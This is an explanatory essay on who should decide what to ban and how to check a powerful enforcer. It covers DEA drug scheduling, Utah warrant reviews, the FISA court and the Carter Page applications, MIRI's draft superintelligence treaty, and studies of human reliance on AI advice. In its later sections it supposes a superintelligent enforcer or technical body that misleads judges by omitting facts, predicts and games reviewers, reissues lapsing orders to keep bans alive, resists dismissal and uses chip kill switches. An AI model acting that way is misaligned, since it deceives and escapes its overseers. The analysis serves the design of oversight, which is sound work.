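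The DEA admitted seven outside parties to the hearing, all opponents of the proposal. According to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026), the agency told at least some supporters that they didn't qualify because the proposal would not harm them. This usefully exposed the agency's case to criticism, but it excluded people who might have argued for a bigger change. On 29 September the judge paused the proceedings at the request of three opponents, who wanted to add a new report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Capriel (2026) reports in *DEA Judge Will Not Reopen Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* that the judge admitted the GAO report on 22 October but refused to hear new testimony about it.

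The parties filed their final briefs by 6 November 2026, and the judge had not yet made his recommendation (Angell, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*, 2026). Recreational marijuana therefore remained in Schedule I. Opponents were also challenging the April order in a federal appeals court, with final briefs due in February 2027 (Legal 500, *The Week In Weed*, 2026).

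Two presidents from rival parties had asked for this change, but four years after the first request the government had made only part of it. The retirement, a change of administration and the opponents' motions explain some of the delay. But the formal procedure took years even though a president can order the DEA to change its position and can replace its head, and nobody could count on being able to replace the head of a superintelligent enforcer.

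### Speed, street knowledge and the agency's own record

One argument for letting the police list drugs is speed, because chemists can alter a molecule before a committee can meet, and American emergency listing works far more quickly than the international schedules. The police also know things that a laboratory doesn't, such as what dealers are selling, under what name and to whom. During the 1970 hearings, a lawyer for the DEA's predecessor accepted that medical use was a question for doctors but said that actual abuse was one for law enforcement. This knowledge is a good reason to make the police give evidence but a weaker reason to let them decide, because they could supply the same evidence to another body.

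The DEA's recent record looks better than the three disputes might suggest. High Times reports that the GAO examined 208 substances on which the DEA took action between 2020 and 2025. The law required a health evaluation for 95 of them. The DEA had reached a final decision on 84 of those by the end of 2025, and all 84 agreed with the health department.

However, the auditors would also have found perfect agreement if the health department had copied the DEA's analysis, as it did with MDMA. The GAO found that the FDA had no written procedures for its evaluations, including for comparing one drug's potential for abuse with another's, which makes it harder to check how independent the advice was. The law required no health evaluation for the other 113 substances, more than half the total.

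Critics say that an enforcer that also lists drugs is judging its own workload and record. Listing a drug makes enforcement easier because prosecutors then need only prove what the drug is, whereas under the Analogue Act they must prove that an unlisted drug resembles a listed one. It may also bring the agency more cases and a stronger claim to money and staff. Removing a drug from the list raises the question, awkward for the agency, of whether years of arrests were worthwhile.

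Marks counted 487 additions to the schedules by the end of 2024 and only 19 removals. The imbalance alone doesn't prove self-interest, because chemists keep inventing dangerous drugs and old ones rarely become safe. His evidence that the DEA uses different standards for adding and removing drugs is more telling. The agency has cited anecdotes from the internet as evidence that a drug is liable to abuse, but when patients said that marijuana had helped them, it dismissed their stories as anecdotes. Doctors might also demand stronger proof before relaxing a ban than before imposing one, but an agency that has defended the ban for decades has an extra reason to do so.

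The act's best protection against this bias is probably the expiry date on emergency listings, because it sets the *default rule*, which determines what happens when nobody reaches a decision. TFMPP became legal again because its emergency listing ran out and the DEA could not get the health department's support for a permanent one. Marijuana's place in Schedule I had no expiry date, so reformers had to persuade the DEA to act, and the ban stayed in place if it did nothing. A listing body could put an expiry date on every entry, so that the enforcer had to justify each ban again every few years. This would suit fast folding if somebody found an antidote to its poisons, but it would also mean that a single missed vote could legalise a technology capable of destroying civilisation.

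## Judges who approve search and surveillance requests

American police normally need a warrant from an independent judge before they search a home. The judge must find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the home holds evidence of it. Police cannot approve their own warrants, whereas the DEA can list the drugs it polices. But the police supply almost everything the judge knows about the case, and the suspect usually does not know about the request, so nobody argues against it.

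A listing body could limit detection in the same way by requiring its enforcer to get a judge's approval before searching a garage for fast folding. This would protect people only if the judge sometimes refused requests for good reasons.

### Three minutes for a warrant

In Utah, an officer applies for a warrant by filling in an online template, and the system alerts the judge on call. It records to the second when the judge opens the request and when they decide. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to examine 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers made to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

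Judges approved over 93 per cent of the applications on first submission. Officers could revise and resubmit rejected applications, and judges eventually approved 98.14 per cent of all applications that officers did not withdraw. The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and one approval in ten took less than a minute.

The median approved affidavit (the officer's sworn statement) contained 979 words. An average adult would need about four minutes to read it, but the median approval took two minutes and 50 seconds, including the time to produce the warrant. Judges probably read legal documents faster than most people, and they can skip the standard wording that makes up much of an affidavit. Even so, the researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. Across all approvals, affidavit length was barely correlated with the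 time a judge spent (0.069, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But in a statistical model that accounted for the judge, the place and the type of case, every ten extra words was associated with about one more second of review.

Utah court officials gave The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) two innocent explanations for very short reviews. A judge may be rereading a corrected application or approving several warrants that rest on the same facts. De Figueiredo and colleagues later tested both explanations by removing resubmissions and near-identical affidavits, and the results hardly changed. Leaving out drink-driving cases, which are simple and urgent, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds.

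Some of the quick approvals were careless. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking, though the request contained nearly 2,700 words of facts. Another spent 39 seconds on a request to search a phone. The resulting warrant allowed the officer to seize "[a] rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but named no owner or address, so it covered anybody's phone that matched the description.

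Differences in how judges handled requests are also good evidence that they did more than sign whatever they received. The median denial took nearly seven minutes, more than twice as long as the median approval. Within a single district, some judges approved almost everything while others approved less than 80 per cent. Former prosecutors were less likely than other judges to approve a request, which surprised the researchers.

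But the differences between judges also create a weakness. Several officers said they sometimes held back a request until a more favourable judge came on duty, and a strict judge gives little protection if the police can wait for a lenient one. A superintelligent enforcer could probably predict each judge's decision far better than a Utah police officer can, so a listing body would have to assign requests to judges at random.

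de Figueiredo and colleagues reject the idea that Utah's judges merely rubber-stamp requests. They think the process probably catches the worst applications and misses subtler faults. They blame the judges' working conditions more than the judges, who handle warrants alongside other urgent duties, hear only one side, and will deal with the same officers again next week. The Utah Judiciary said that the article contained inaccuracies and that its methods had problems, according to KSL NewsRadio.

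The study's most important limitation, which the researchers stress, is that nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications deserved approval. The state did not keep the text of denied applications for long, so the researchers could not compare them with the approved ones. They read 231 randomly chosen approved applications and found that most were justified but several had very weak grounds. If police rarely ask for a warrant without good reason, an approval rate of 98 per cent could be about right.

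A judge's careless approval also makes a bad search easier to defend later. Under the good-faith exception in American law, prosecutors may use evidence obtained under an invalid warrant if the officers honestly relied on it. Likewise, if a court approved an enforcer's requests without reading them, the enforcer could answer any complaint by pointing to the court's permission.

### A court that hears only the government

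The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington considers requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists inside the United States. It has 11 judges, and one of them handles each routine application, according to the website PolicyRisk. Typically the FBI gathers the facts, Justice Department lawyers write the application, and a senior official signs it. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or is working for one. The target has no lawyer before the court and usually never learns of the request.

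Much of the court's scrutiny happens before the government files a formal application. The government must submit a proposed version at least seven days before filing, and it may rewrite or withdraw the request after hearing the court's questions. Glenn Gerstell, a former chief lawyer of the National Security Agency, told The Record that this informal exchange gives the government "a better idea of what the judges might be willing to approve".

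Two official counts for 2025 make the court look very different because one covers final applications and the other covers proposed ones. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that it filed 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches that year. Of these, 250 asked for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250 and modified eight. The courts' administrators recorded 257 proposed applications, of which the court granted 157 unchanged, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full.

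The court changed about 3 per cent of the surveillance requests by the first count, but changed or refused 39 per cent by the second. The second count is the better measure of scrutiny because it includes requests that the government altered or withdrew in response to the court's objections. However, this count does not show how large the changes were, because removing the wrong person's email account from an order and correcting a small detail each count as one modification. An agency that expects cuts can also ask for more than it needs.

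Judges can approve a request while raising a serious objection, which a count of approvals would miss. In March 2026 a judge of the court renewed for another year the programme known as Section 702, under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. In the same ruling, the judge objected to tools that agencies had built to help analysts process the messages. The American Prospect (2026) reported that the public learned of this only because The New York Times found out.

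### What the judges could not see about Carter Page

In the court's best-known failure, four of its judges in turn approved surveillance of Carter Page between October 2016 and June 2017. Page was a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and the FBI suspected him of working with Russia. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported at least 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications, so the failure had little to do with how quickly anyone read them.

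Page had for several years been an approved contact of another American intelligence agency. He had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers, including an interaction cited in the first application. The judges did not know this, so they could not consider an innocent explanation for those dealings. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave the FBI an account that cast doubt on those reports, but the FBI did not tell the court about the inconsistencies when it asked for renewals. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" for the other agency. He later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

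The inspector general found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents on the case had meant to mislead the court, but he was not satisfied with their explanations. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications, both of which the court had approved, had lacked sufficient grounds.

Reading the applications more carefully would have helped judges very little, because they could not have found facts that the FBI had left out. The FBI's own safeguard required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual statement in an application. This could expose false statements, but it also could not reveal omissions.

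The applications to surveil Page may have been unusually bad. In March 2020 the inspector general reported on a sample of 29 others. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements. The Justice Department reviewed the 29 cases, found only two errors that mattered, and concluded that neither made the surveillance invalid. This is reassuring about the accuracy of what the FBI wrote, but less so about omissions, which are harder to find by checking sentences against a file.

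A superintelligent enforcer could mislead a judge without lying. No judge could read everything the enforcer knew, so any request to inspect a hospital for fast folding would leave most of it out. The enforcer would have to choose which facts to include, and that choice could determine whether the judge approved the inspection.

### Outside advisers and later reforms

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 let the surveillance court hear from someone other than the government. If an application raises a new or significant question of law, the court should appoint an outside adviser, called an *amicus curiae* ("friend of the court"), unless it finds this inappropriate. Each year, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must name the advisers and state how often the court decided against appointing one in its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

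The court rarely appoints advisers relative to its workload, which was 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Most applications apply settled law to new facts, so they do not need an adviser. None of the judges in Page's case appointed one. An adviser might have questioned how much weight Steele's reports deserved, but one who read only the application would have lacked the same facts as the judge. After the inspector general's report, the court did appoint one, former Justice Department official David Kris, to assess the FBI's plans for reform.

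Congress made further changes in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024. Officials must now swear to the facts in an application, and where feasible, renewals go to the judge who heard the original request. Lawyers designated by the court write an analysis of the weaknesses in applications aimed at Americans. The courts must also publish how often they use their contempt power. Sworn statements and the threat of punishment give officials a reason to disclose unfavorable facts, but the court can punish an omission only if someone discovers it.

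The act also lets some members of Congress attend the court's proceedings. Critics told The Record that these visitors would lack the context to understand what they saw. Before a hearing, the government may have rewritten the application to meet the court's objections.

### Two courts that approve 98 per cent

A court that filters requests well can have the same approval rate as one that never reads them, so a high rate does not prove rubber-stamping, though it is often taken as proof. In an invented example, the police in each of two cities consider 1,000 searches a year, 200 of them on weak grounds.

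In the first city, the judge reads everything. Rejections waste police time and damage the police's reputation, so they drop 180 of the weak requests. That leaves 820 requests, 20 of them weak, and the judge rejects 16 of those 20. In the second city, the judge checks only that the form is complete. The police submit all 1,000 requests, and the judge rejects 20 for missing signatures, which are equally common in strong and weak requests.

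| | Judge who reads | Judge who checks the form |
|---|---|---|
| Weak requests the police drop | 180 | 0 |
| Applications submitted | 820 | 1,000 |
| Applications denied | 16, all weak | 20, of which 4 weak |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Weak searches approved | 4 of 804 | 196 of 980 |

The approval rates match, but people in the second city undergo 49 times as many unjustified searches. The approval rate depends on the share of applications that are weak (*w*), the share of weak ones the judge rejects (*c*), and the share of sound ones the judge rejects (*f*).

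approval rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*

For the first judge, *w* is about 0.024, *c* is 0.8 and *f* is zero. For the second, *w* is 0.2, and *c* and *f* are both 0.02. Many other combinations also give 98 per cent, so you cannot work out *c* from the approval rate alone, and *c* is what people worried about rubber stamps want to know.

The most direct way to measure *c* is for inspectors to slip 50 weak applications into each judge's queue and cancel any resulting warrants before the police act on them. The first judge would reject about 40 and the second about one. The test would detect a rubber stamp because the inspectors would vary the merits of the requests and see whether the decisions changed. de Figueiredo and colleagues propose milder random audits, in which another judge reviews the decisions. They warn against just forcing judges to take longer, since a judge could open the file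 and wait.

*Hit rates*, the share of searches that find what the police were looking for, are easier to collect. If a sound search succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a weak one 10 per cent, the first city's hit rate would be about 60 per cent and the second city's about 50 per cent. In practice nobody knows those success rates in advance, so hit rates are more useful for comparing judges who receive similar requests than for grading a single court.

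Records of abandoned requests would help too. The first city's police would have 180 of them, and the second city's would have none. The surveillance court's count of proposed applications is a partial record, since it omits ideas that officials dropped before contacting the court. But the agency controls its records of abandoned requests, and it could write bad drafts just to abandon them.

Written reasons would be harder to fake, at least for a human judge in a hurry. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that groups in Utah wanted the law to require judges to explain each approval in writing. A judge who didn't read the requests would soon be copying the same paragraph into each approval, so reasons that mention the particular facts of a case suggest that somebody read the request.

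Even if the police do drop weak requests, the judge may not be the reason. Steinberg (2010), in *Zealous Officers and Neutral Magistrates*, agrees that judges often approve standardised applications within minutes. But he argues that officers are more careful than the courts assume, because police departments train them in the rules and discipline them when a trial court throws out evidence. Under this theory, officers filter their requests partly because they fear the later trial. An enforcer that locks a garage and disables the equipment may never face a trial, so a listing body that copied only the warrant would lose that second check.

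By these tests, Utah falls between the two invented cities. The long denials and the differences between judges suggest that judges were filtering requests, but the 46-second approval of a night raid shows that some requests got almost no scrutiny. The surveillance court looks more like the first city because it made many modifications, but only in catching faults that a judge could find in the application.

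Both hypothetical judges would also have approved the applications to surveil Page if those applications had looked sound on paper. Planted test applications would not have exposed the problem unless inspectors left facts out of some of them and gave the judge a way to look for those facts. Detecting such omissions requires someone to compare what the agency told the court with what the agency knew.

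### Checking a machine's requests

A superintelligent enforcer could get nearly all its requests approved by predicting which ones would fail, then either dropping them or rewriting them until they persuaded the judge. The applications that reached the court would look equally good either way. Judges who almost never found a fault would also have less reason to keep looking.

Finding enough people to read the requests would be fairly easy. If the enforcer made 10,000 requests a day and each took three minutes to review, as in Utah, 63 people working eight hours a day could handle them all. Allowing an hour for each would take 1,250 people, which is still a small number for a worldwide institution, but all of them would be reading the enforcer's own account.

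Checking that account against the underlying evidence takes far more work. For the review that included the four Page applications, the inspector general's staff examined more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. Nobody could do that for every request, but auditing a random sample might deter deception if the enforcer could not predict which requests the auditors would choose. The inspector general could also read the emails and messages that FBI staff had sent one another. A machine that gathers the facts and writes the application by itself might leave no such correspondence, so the listing body would have to require it to keep records from the start, and would need a way to check that they were complete.

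## A draft treaty on superintelligence and its list of banned research

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, have drafted a treaty that sets out how states could ban lines of AI research and who would decide what the ban covers. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, dates from November 2025. It gives the United States and China a veto over changes to the list of banned research, but a technical staff writes the entries, and its director can impose one for thirty days without either country's approval.

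The drafters want to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet. They define superintelligence as an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly use that definition, because nobody can reliably predict a new system's abilities before training it, and checking afterwards may be too late. The draft therefore restricts the amount of computation used to train a system and research into better training methods, both of which an inspector can look for earlier. If it restricted only one, developers could keep improving their systems through the other.

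### Two countries and a technical body

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement. It acts by consensus, so either country can block any decision, including a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Other states can join the coalition and recommend amendments, but the Council does not have to adopt them. The draft does not specify which countries might later join the Council, and each new member would also have a veto.

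A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. The Council appoints its Director-General for four years and can reappoint them once. The body coordinates the tracking of AI chips and the checks on how their owners use them. Its Research Controls division both decides which research to ban and designs the checks on whether anyone is doing it. These checks may include interviews with researchers, records of where they work, and American and Chinese auditors inside selected organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that a few people working on an unusual approach with ordinary hardware would be much harder to find.

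A body that both lists banned research and verifies compliance is closer to the American DEA than to the chemical weapons inspectorate. However, the technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, and each country runs its own verification through its intelligence services. Both could often check the experts' work themselves, as Britain can with its laboratory at Porton Down.

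States also enforce the agreement. If a state has credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence in breach of it, the state may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Experts do much of the listing and governments use the force, which almost reverses the formula in which people list dangerous technologies and a machine enforces the bans.

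### Limits on computation and a list of permitted methods

The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs. It sets three bands.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for work such as medical technology |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only methods on a whitelist |
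| Below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |

The top limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art when the drafters chose the limit. The ban on further training of existing models starts at 10²³ FLOP. Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

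The "AI Technique Whitelist" works the opposite way from the chemical and drug schedules. In the middle band, every method is forbidden until the technical body approves it. A developer therefore gains nothing by designing around the wording of a ban, as the seller of the two-day folding kit might. But a harmless and useful method also has to wait for approval. Below 10²² FLOP, only the list of restricted research applies.

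### Who can change what counts as banned research

Article VIII names four kinds of Restricted Research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of training AI outside monitored facilities, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs. These are class entries, and much of their wording is vague. A new training method falls under the first entry only if it would "significantly" raise a system's capabilities or "dramatically" cut the computation needed. A saving of 90 per cent is clearly dramatic, but a saving of 30 per cent might not be. Research on a single application, such as medical diagnosis, is still allowed as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

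The Research Controls division classifies all such research as Controlled or Banned. Scientists may continue Controlled research while their government monitors it. Governments must stop Banned research, and may not fund, teach or publish it. The division also interprets the definitions of both categories, answers researchers' questions about them, and can change them. Every member state sends a representative to the division, and smaller countries have no other role in the listing. The draft contains no rule for how the representatives reach a decision. The drafters cite as a precedent the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which settles everyday questions about what counts as a nuclear secret.

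The emergency power belongs to the Director-General alone. If waiting would pose a security risk, he or she can immediately change the computation thresholds, the number of chips that owners may keep unmonitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and any member can block approval. By comparison, an American emergency listing of a drug lasts two years.

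### A new training method on day 0

Suppose that on day 0 a university laboratory in a member state discovers how to train a general-purpose AI with a tenth of the usual computation. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could then do in about ten weeks the training that used to take two years.

Some restrictions apply before anyone classifies the method. It is not on the whitelist, so nobody may use it in a training run above 10²² FLOP. It also fits the first entry in Article VIII, so it is Restricted Research from the start. The laboratory's government must provide a secure way to report such accidental discoveries, and the report goes to Research Controls. But nobody has yet classified the method as Controlled or Banned, and the draft has no rule for the interim. Article I bars states from permitting work that materially advances towards superintelligence, which suggests that the laboratory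 should stop, although Article IV's exemption of small models from oversight suggests that it may continue with small experiments.

On day 3 the Director-General declares the method Banned and lowers the monitoring threshold from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP to offset the tenfold saving. Both changes take effect at once. The American government wants to keep them, but the Chinese government refuses because its companies hope to use the method in factory robots. The two governments' roles could easily be reversed.

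On day 33 both changes lapse. The threshold returns to 10²² FLOP, and the method returns to whatever its status was on day 2. The refusal does not help the Chinese companies train large models, because the method would have to be added to the whitelist and the United States could veto that. But anyone may again train below 10²² FLOP without approval, and with the new method such a run gives results that used to take 10²³ FLOP. A deadlock therefore keeps the method out of large training runs but may leave it available for small ones, an outcome neither country proposed.

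Research Controls might not need the emergency power. It could classify the method as Banned under the existing entry, and Article VIII gives classifications no expiry date. China could presumably veto the classification, because each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. But China would have to notice that the division had used its interpretation of the entry to do what the Council had just declined to do.

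The Director-General could also issue the same order again on day 34. The draft doesn't forbid this, and repeated thirty-day orders would amount to a permanent ban that the Council never approved. Dismissing the Director-General probably takes consensus, so the United States could keep him or her in office. China could try to use its general veto against each new order, but if that veto covers emergency orders, either country could cancel one on its first day, and no order would be guaranteed to last thirty days.

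The United States might even enforce the ban after losing the vote. It could sabotage the laboratory's chips as a Protective Action, arguing that the experiments were aimed at superintelligence. This would be harder to argue for small experiments than for a large training run, because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above the limits has that aim but doesn't presume it of small experiments. The Council would then review whether the sabotage was necessary and proportionate. If a finding against the United States needs consensus, as the Council's general rule suggests, the American member could block it.

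### What happens if the Council stays silent

The draft treaty is unclear about what happens to a non-urgent change if a Council member neither approves nor refuses it. Under Article III, the technical body "proposes" changes to technical definitions, which implies that nothing changes until the Council agrees. Under Articles IV and VIII, it "may modify" the thresholds and the definitions of restricted research, which implies that a change stands until somebody vetoes it. One refusal defeats the change on either reading, but if a member stays silent, the old list remains in force on the first reading and the new one takes effect on the second. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so a country might strike out an entry years after others had begun to rely on it.

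Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but the general clause there lists six articles whose details the technical body may propose to change, and Article VIII is not among them. Only the emergency clause mentions it. The article on revising the agreement also omits it. The omissions look like a mistake, because an earlier draft includes Article VIII in both places and the drafters' commentary treats research definitions as changeable under Article III. A government that disliked a new ban could still make a respectable legal argument that only a formal amendment could impose it.

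MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the agreement from May 2026, supports the second reading. It says that the Research Controls division "owns and updates" the research restrictions and that the Council can veto most of the technical body's changes. If that is what the drafters intend, two busy or inattentive governments would leave the power to list banned research largely with the experts.

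The drafters present the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it. But it also makes the agreement just as hard to tighten. If the Council could not agree to lower the limit on computation, the ban would in effect loosen as the computation needed for a given capability fell. The paper cites an estimate that this amount has been falling threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years permit a system that once needed nine times as much computation. A ban on research should slow this decline, but the drafters expect that some progress may continue despite it. A post from MIRI's Technical Governance Team in December 2025 suggested that the computation needed to catch up with existing systems might be falling much faster, perhaps sixtyfold a year.

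### From fifteen votes to two vetoes

The drafters made their biggest changes to the listing power before they published the November text. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The institutions in that draft resemble those of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

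| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, five of them permanent members | The United States and China at first |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority of members voting | Approval by every member |
| Training runs from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days | Written approval from both countries' inspectors |
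| Methods allowed in those runs | No whitelist | Only those on the whitelist |
| AI research outside machine learning | All restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification |

Under the earlier rules, China's refusal would not have ended the ban on the new training method, because eight votes would have kept it in place if all 15 members had voted. The drafters chose a smaller Council because they thought it would respond faster and reflect who holds power over AI. They are probably right that neither the United States nor China would let thirteen other members outvote it on this subject. But a small council is fast only when its members agree, and these two have more reasons than most pairs of countries to suspect each other's motives.

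The May 2026 summary keeps the veto, the thirty-day rule and the thresholds. The version in a conference's proceedings, dated July 2026, leaves the treaty text to the longer paper but mentions a public statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Critics have objected that a research ban would also slow the safety research that is supposed to make lifting the ban possible. Researchers learn from experiments on capable systems and could use those systems as assistants. The drafters answer a version of this objection. They grant that a far more cautious AI industry might be able to automate safety research, but they call trying this an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems, and systems strong enough to solve them may be too dangerous to trust.

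One reader summed up the draft's articles on research as creating a committee to decide what counts as research on human-level AI, then banning that research. A member of the drafting team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The summary is blunt but fair. The draft gives far more precise instructions for counting chips than for recognising banned research, mainly because counting chips is easier.

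The drafters also consider whether their plan would help authoritarian governments, since it tracks researchers and concentrates AI hardware in a few places. They reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. That is a reason to prefer the treaty to the race, but it doesn't explain who would stop the only two governments with votes on the Council from agreeing to ban research for reasons unrelated to safety.

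### If the technical body were superintelligent

The draft does not give this work to a superintelligent system, and Article I would forbid anyone to build one. But suppose the Council amended the agreement to put such a system in the Director-General's place and left every other rule unchanged.

The veto would be harder to use well. A country has to try a training method to find out whether it is as dangerous as the technical body claims, and nobody may try it once it is Banned. Schedule I had a similar effect on research into MDMA. If the technical body has human staff, a country can at least ask its own scientists whether the claim is plausible. A superintelligent system might report a danger in combining three published techniques that look harmless separately, and the forbidden experiment could be the only way to check. The Council could exempt one laboratory in each country, but each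 government would then suspect the other of using its exemption to build superintelligence.

Human staff might issue a few dozen rulings a year, but a machine could issue thousands a day, so it would matter far more what happens when the Council doesn't respond to a ruling. If changes to the list stood until somebody vetoed them, the system would write nearly all of the list, and the Council would catch an occasional mistake. If changes lapsed unless both members approved them, the Council would keep the power to decide, but it would approve entries slowly or without reading them. Either country could also stop the list from growing by doing nothing. The second rule is still better for anyone who wants people to hold the listing power, and the Council could reserve its time for the entries that affect the most people.

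A system could keep an expired ban in effect by rewording it slightly each month and issuing it as a new emergency order. It would also be hard to dismiss. If dismissal takes consensus, a country that benefited from the system's decisions could block its removal. The eight-year limit on a Director-General's service would help only if the two countries could still switch the system off.

Governments would keep one strong check on the system because they do the enforcing. If it banned a harmless method, they could refuse to punish the people who used it. They would lose much of this check if the system also controlled the hardware. Article VII allows inspectors to rely on chips with remote switches, which let the Council disable the chips when it cannot verify what they are doing. A superintelligent technical body with access to those switches could enforce its own list without asking any government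 to act.

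## Experiments on people who judge the advice of a more capable AI

In many recent experiments, a person makes the final decision after hearing from an AI that usually knows more about the question. Most of the questions have known answers, so researchers can count how often people follow bad advice or reject good advice. Nobody can count these errors for the states that vote on drugs or the judges who approve warrants. The AI advisers fall far short of superintelligence, and the participants are mostly students, online workers and doctors. But like a listing body whose enforcer has proposed a ban, the participants must decide whether to trust a more capable adviser.

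*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. A committee that over-relied on its enforcer might ban a harmless vaccine technique, while one that under-relied on it might leave fast folding legal despite a correct warning about the poisons.

To measure either mistake, researchers need to know what people thought before they heard the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only the cases in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's. When the two answers match, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway. The near-unanimous votes for WHO's proposals in March 2026 are hard to interpret for the same reason.

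### Why stricter checking can cause more mistakes

In an invented example, an enforcer sends a committee 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The table compares four ways of handling them.

| Committee | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overruled | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting: accepts everything | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Random: rejects one in five without reading | 40 | 190 | 230 |
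| Suspicious: rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Discerning: rejects 60% of wrong advice and 2% of right advice | 20 | 19 | 39 |

The suspicious committee has real skill, since it is six times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. It still makes more than twice as many mistakes as the trusting committee, because it sees many more right recommendations than wrong ones.

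As in the formula for warrants, *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *c* and *f* are the shares of wrong and right ones that the committee rejects. Checking reduces the total number of mistakes only if

*c* / *f* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

A human veto is harder to justify by accuracy alone when the adviser is more accurate. If the enforcer's advice is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the committee must be more than 19 times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice for its vetoes to improve accuracy. If the advice is wrong once in 1,000 times, the committee must be more than 999 times as likely to do so.

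This calculation wrongly treats all mistakes as equally bad. An enforcer with aims of its own might give 950 honest recommendations so that the committee would accept the 50 that served those aims. A committee might sensibly reject a hundred honest recommendations to block one of those 50. But refusing to list a true black ball could also end civilisation, so being suspicious of every recommendation isn't safe either.

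### Radiologists who trusted an AI too much and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Researchers first described it in aviation.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The radiologists could check each suggestion against the image, whereas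 delegates who could not test a poison would have even less basis for judging the enforcer's opinion.

Other radiologists have made the opposite mistake. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them by one common measure, yet its help did not improve their accuracy on average. The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the doctors gave the AI's output too little weight. Telling a committee to trust its adviser less would be a poor general rule, because members of the same profession can trust an AI too much or too little.

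Some of the evidence for automation bias may reflect participants' boredom more than a tendency to trust machines. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks that resembled their own work. Delegates would have a stake in the outcome, which should make them more careful, but few would be experts on the technologies they voted on.

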